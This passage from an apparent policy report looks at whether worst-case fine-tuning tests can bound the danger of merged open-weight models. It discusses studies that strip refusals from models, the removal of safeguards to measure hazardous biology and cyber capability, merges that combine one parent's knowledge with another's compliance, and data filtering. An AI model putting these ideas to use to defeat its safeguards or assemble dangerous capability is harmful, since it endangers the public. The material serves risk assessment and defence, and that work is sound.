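A developer cannot test every merge others might make, but it can fine-tune its own model to be as dangerous as possible and test the result. If that version stays below the danger threshold, the fine-tuning bound gives the developer some reason to expect that merges will too. The test works well for merges that weaken refusals, but it can underestimate a merge whose other parent had more relevant training than the developer used.

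### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released its weights. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could train an existing model much further but could not train a comparable one from scratch.

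The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best methods for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. They first made a version that almost never refused harmful requests and found that this did not have to weaken its other abilities. They then trained the model for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and separately for hacking.

The model with its safeguards scored zero on one set of questions about planning biological attacks because it refused to answer. After training that removed its refusals, it scored above the human experts. A test of the model as released would have measured its refusals and shown almost nothing about what it knew. The model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data for that skill.

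The main comparison was with o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model, also without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of four biology tests and below it on the other three. On four other tests, which came from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss was weaker than o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High.

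Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it added little to the existing risk. They did not fine-tune those other models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. The comparison matters for deciding whether a release adds risk, but much less for merges, because gpt-oss can normally be merged only with closely related models.

### The safety gap

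OpenAI's test took a large team and budget. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper version of one part of it. Their free software, from the research group FAR.AI, removes a model's safeguards and compares the model before and after. They estimate what they call effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

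The safety gap is the difference between this product with the safeguards removed and with them intact. To measure compliance, the researchers wrote a program that generated 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

They applied the toolkit to ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap widened as the models got larger. This makes sense because larger models contain more knowledge, so their refusals hide more. Testing only the released version therefore becomes more misleading as models improve.

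The product of knowledge and compliance helps explain how a merge can be more dangerous than both parents without gaining any ability. In this invented example, the merge's knowledge and compliance both lie between its parents'.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A, as released | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Parent B, as released | 45% | 90% | 40.5% |
| Merge | 65% | 80% | 52% |
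| Parent A, safeguards removed | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |

The merge scores 11.5 points higher than its more dangerous parent because it has most of A's knowledge and most of B's willingness. Tests of both parents as released would have missed this, but a test of A with its safeguards removed would have covered it, because A then scores higher than the merge.

The product is a rough measure. A model that guesses every WMDP answer and complies with every request scores 25%, although it knows nothing useful. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different questions, so a model might comply mainly with the requests it cannot answer well. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a direct measure would need dangerous questions with expert answers, and that publishing them would be risky.

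### Why fine-tuning might cover merges

The argument for testing a fine-tuned model in place of its merges has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A merge is one possible set of weights, and fine-tuning could in principle reach the same weights or others that behave the same way.
2. The developer's fine-tuning finds weights at least as dangerous as those of any merge that people will make.
3. Therefore, if the fine-tuned model stays below the threshold, so will every merge.

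The first premise is nearly always true if the developer trains all the weights, but it can fail if the developer trains only a small adapter. Adding two rank-16 adapters can produce a change of rank 32, which no single rank-16 adapter can represent. A developer who tests only small adapters has therefore explored a smaller range of changes than people can make by merging them.

The second premise is much harder to defend, because fine-tuning does not find every set of weights it could reach. It starts from one model, uses the data available, and stops when the budget runs out. In the Japanese mathematics experiment, the merge outscored every fine-tuned parent. Fine-tuning could in principle have produced the merge's weights, but the training used in that experiment did not.

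Still, that training was brief, whereas OpenAI put in far more effort and aimed it directly at the hazard. Most public fine-tuned models come from people with smaller budgets and harmless purposes, and averaging usually weakens what each parent contributes. A strong worst-case test therefore probably covers most merges with the models available at the time. But that is a judgment about likely partners and budgets, and nobody has tested it by comparing a strongly fine-tuned model with a wide search over merges.

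### A merge can contain more training than the test

Merging models costs almost nothing because other people have already paid for the training. Suppose a developer spends $1 million fine-tuning its model for dangerous biology, finds that it stays below the threshold, and releases the weights. A drug company then spends $5 million training the same model to design molecules and publishes the result. Someone can merge the company's model with an uncensored version of the developer's model in a few minutes.

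In this example, the company's model might have crossed the threshold on its own, in which case the developer's test would have failed even without merging. Merging adds an easy way to combine the company's expertise with someone else's removal of refusals, or with a third person's work on planning and using tools.

Merging can also combine many small fine-tuning efforts. If the 1,962 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B cost an average of $1,000 each, their training cost almost $2 million in total. No merge could use all of that training, since each parent contributes less as more are added. But someone could merge the few most relevant models, and a million-dollar test of the original model would not necessarily have covered them.

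The test also becomes less informative over time. A partner that appears two years after release may have been trained on data from a newer, stronger model, which the developer could not have included in its test. By then, the developer cannot withdraw the original weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b over 3 million times a month, and that nobody can reliably stop them from using and sharing the copies.

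A developer can reduce the first weakness by adding merges to its worst-case test. A new base model has no public fine-tuned versions to merge yet, but the developer can make its own. It could fine-tune one copy for biological knowledge, another for troubleshooting experiments and a third for long tasks with tools, then search over merges of the three. It would then compare the best merge with a single copy fine-tuned for all three at once. If the merge scored higher, the single copy's score would not be an upper bound. Otherwise, the second premise would have held in this test, but only for these three copies.

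The second weakness is a reason to test after release, whenever a much stronger related model becomes available. The results would come too late to prevent the original release, but they could be used to warn people about a dangerous combination and to help decide whether to release the next model.

### How large a safety margin would have to be

A developer could also leave a safety margin by requiring a model to score well below the threshold. The margin would have to be at least as large as the gain a merge might bring, and the published gains differ greatly. The table shows the highest score a parent could have under a 60% limit if the developer used each published gain as the margin.

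| Merge and test | Gain over the best parent | Highest score a parent could have |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base and instruction-tuned, WMDP | 1.7 points | 58.3% |
| Llama and OpenBioLLM, ordinary medicine and biology | 2.3 points | 57.7% |
| Gemma base and instruction-tuned, WMDP | 2.4 points | 57.6% |
| Mathematics and programming adapters, problems that need both | 6.9 points | 53.1% |
| Japanese and mathematics models (13 billion weights), mathematics in Japanese | 18.0 points | 42.0% |
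| One Japanese and two mathematics models, mathematics in Japanese | 22.0 points | 38.0% |

The gains are small on tests of knowledge that the parents largely shared and large on tasks that required a different skill from each parent. An attack would also require several skills, so the larger gains are the better guide for a cautious developer, even though they come from harmless subjects. A margin of three points would cover both WMDP gains in the table, but perhaps none of the gains from merging models that each have a different skill needed for an attack.

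A margin of 22 points is hardly practical on WMDP. Guessing scores about 25%, so a parent could exceed guessing by only 13 points. Current open-weight models score far above that limit. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78.1% to 86.4% for four of them. A merge could raise the highest of these scores by at most 13.6 points, however much more dangerous it made the model.

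Harder tests leave more room to see a gain. On BioLP-Bench, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the same four models scored between 12.5% and 25.0%. But a margin of a fixed number of points may not suit such a test. Merging the larger Japanese pair raised the score from the best parent's 13.2% to 31.2%, a gain of 18 points or a factor of about 2.4. For a model that scores 25%, adding 18 points gives 43%, while applying the same factor gives 59%. There is no reason to expect exactly that factor on laboratory protocols, but the choice between adding points and multiplying can change the estimate considerably.

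Developers also need to allow for measurement error. When Meta tested its model's practical knowledge of human pathogens, the model scored 31.2%, with a margin of error of 7.8 points. With a 60% limit, a developer who allowed 22 points for merging and 8 for error could approve only models that scored 30% or less. Developers would need to allow additional points for repeated merging, since the best Mistral merge scored almost three points higher than its original parents after several rounds.

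The margin for merging can probably be smaller if the developer applies it to a worst-case fine-tuned model instead of the released one, because the fine-tuned score already includes some of what a merge could bring out. The Japanese merge beat the best fine-tuned parent by 8.8 points and the best parent without that fine-tuning by 22. But one experiment in school mathematics is a poor basis for a margin in biology, and nobody has measured the same difference on a dangerous capability.

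### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the base model

A developer can try to reduce the dangerous capabilities that a merge could bring out, instead of measuring them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the data before training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the final stage and put back those that seemed harmless. Filtering increased training computation by less than 1%.

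The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions in WMDP, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models were also substantially resistant to relearning the biology, even with 10,000 steps of training on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

This is a strong result compared with earlier safeguards, but the attack was small compared with the one OpenAI imagined. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so 300 million tokens require

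6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A single data-center processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in about nine hours. The text is probably harder to obtain than the computing power. The experiment therefore does not show how well the models would resist an attacker with $1 million and a good collection of data.

Filtering is particularly useful against merging because parents usually have to share an ancestor, and if that ancestor lacks the knowledge, all its descendants start without it. To get a parent with the knowledge, someone must first train it into one of those descendants, which is the attack that these models resisted. But once one person succeeds and publishes the weights, anyone can merge them with another descendant and skip the training.

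The obvious experiment is to teach one filtered model the missing biology, merge it with a filtered model that reasons well, and test the result at several mixing weights. None of the four main contributions that O'Brien and colleagues list is such a test, but another of their findings suggests that the merge could work. The filtered models lacked the hazardous facts but could still apply them when they appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. But in the experiments with invented facts, models often failed to connect knowledge from two adapters even when each fact was present, so only a direct test would show which result applies here.

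Filtering also doesn't always work. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been filtered this way. After removing refusals from both, they found that the two did about equally well on biology. Casper and colleagues suggest that success depends on details of the filter, and complain that developers often publish too little about their filters to compare them. An assessor therefore needs to test a filtered model in the same way as any other, by trying to put the hazardous knowledge back.

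### What recent release reports cover

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A month later, OpenAI argued in its gpt-oss model card that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Merging is feasible, but the main tests in OpenAI's gpt-oss study used further training instead.

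Not all later reports have followed OpenAI's in testing malicious fine-tuning. Meta's May 2026 report covers Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion weights. Meta tested it on cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and honesty, and found its dangerous capabilities no greater than those of three other open-weight models on most tests. For example, Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but said it intended to include such tests in future.

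The report's main text does not mention merging, and Meta's assumption is a poor reason to leave it out. Merging takes far less skill than fine-tuning, so someone who could not fine-tune a model could still merge it with a version that an expert fine-tuned and published.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers much more. Beam has 501 billion weights, which Reflection AI released under a license that allows almost any use. The company compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models, hired outside firms to attack it, and ran a small trial in which 20 people without scientific training tried to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten people who used Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used Kimi K3, another open-weight model.

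The safety chapter does not describe a worst-case fine-tuning test or a test of merges that users might make. The only modified models it covers are two compressed versions of Beam, which refused or redirected 88.5% and 89.7% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the full version. Reflection AI offers Beam as a base for fine-tuning but did not report the same check of its safeguards after fine-tuning.

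The report uses "merging" to mean distillation, not weight averaging. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of its teachers. Reflection AI trained one version of Beam for difficult tasks and another for safety, then trained a third model to learn from both. The company tested the combined model instead of assuming it would behave like its safety teacher. It found that refusals of harmful requests had fallen by 4.4% relative to that teacher, while answers to harmless requests had risen by 9.9%.

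Both companies based their conclusions mainly on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with other models. This can be reasonable for a single model but is less suited to merges, because a model's average rank doesn't show which skills it could contribute. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the human pathogen test, although only a point ahead of several others, and ranked eleventh on a practical DNA design task. A related model that handled practical tasks better could complement Beam in a merge. Scores that vary this much between skills are a reason to test a model's merges, even if the model is unremarkable overall.

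### The European rule measures computation

The law might require someone to test a merge after release if nobody tested it before. In the European Union, the AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. Someone who merges models at home and never shares the result is not putting anything on the market, so they probably would not count as a provider.

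Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies and shares a model becomes a provider only if the change to the model is significant. One indication of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

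A merge comes nowhere near these limits. Suppose a base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

| Activity | Operations | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 7.2 × 10²³ | |
| Limit for a modification (one third) | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Fine-tuning a parent on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.02% |
| Testing 1,000 merges on 1,069 problems, 500 tokens each | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.004% |
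| One linear average of two models | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00000000001% |

The average takes two multiplications and one addition per weight. Even if regulators also counted the search for a good recipe and the fine-tuning of both parents, the total would stay far below the limit.

Computation is a sensible proxy for how much fine-tuning changes a model, since more training usually means more change. It is almost useless as a proxy for merging, which can raise or lower a score by 20 points with very little computation. The computation limit is only an indication, so regulators could still decide that a particular merge had changed a model significantly. But they would need evidence about the merged model's capabilities, and the person who made it has no clear duty to produce any.

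The original developer remains the provider of the original model, but does not become the provider of a merge with different weights that someone else made. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem with open-weight models in general, which often pass through many hands in several countries, making it hard to say who is accountable for harm. Merging makes this harder because a merge has several parents, and each parent's developer can blame another.

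### Who should have to test?

Only the original developer can act before the weights are public, and it usually has the most money, expertise and access to dangerous test material. However, it cannot foresee every model that others will merge with its own, and holding it responsible for their choices could discourage open releases, which help outside researchers study models and find their flaws. The law could address much of this concern by requiring a strong worst-case fine-tuning test and a search over merges with the best partner models available at the time, without making the developer responsible for every later merge.

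The person who merges the models is the first to have the result and knows which parents and settings went into it. That person can test the merge directly, without a bound or a forecast. But many are hobbyists, who could afford a single automated test for a few dollars but could not run trials with human participants or tests that need security clearance. Malicious people would ignore a duty to test, so it would mainly affect those who publish merges in good faith. It would still be useful, because Ma and colleagues showed that such people can weaken refusals without meaning to. At a minimum, they could be required to name the parents and the recipe, so that others can repeat the merge and test it.

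Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can see which published models are popular and which share an ancestor. Running one test at the $2.26 Cybench price on each of the roughly 100,000 models people add each month would cost about $226,000 a month. Testing only the most downloaded merges would cost much less. But hosting sites never see private merges, and removing a model does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

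Publishing the results could also do harm, because a public ranking of merges by hazardous knowledge would let an attacker choose parents with much less searching. A site could avoid this by reporting high scores privately to the uploader, the original developer and a government safety institute, and publishing only whether it had tested the model.
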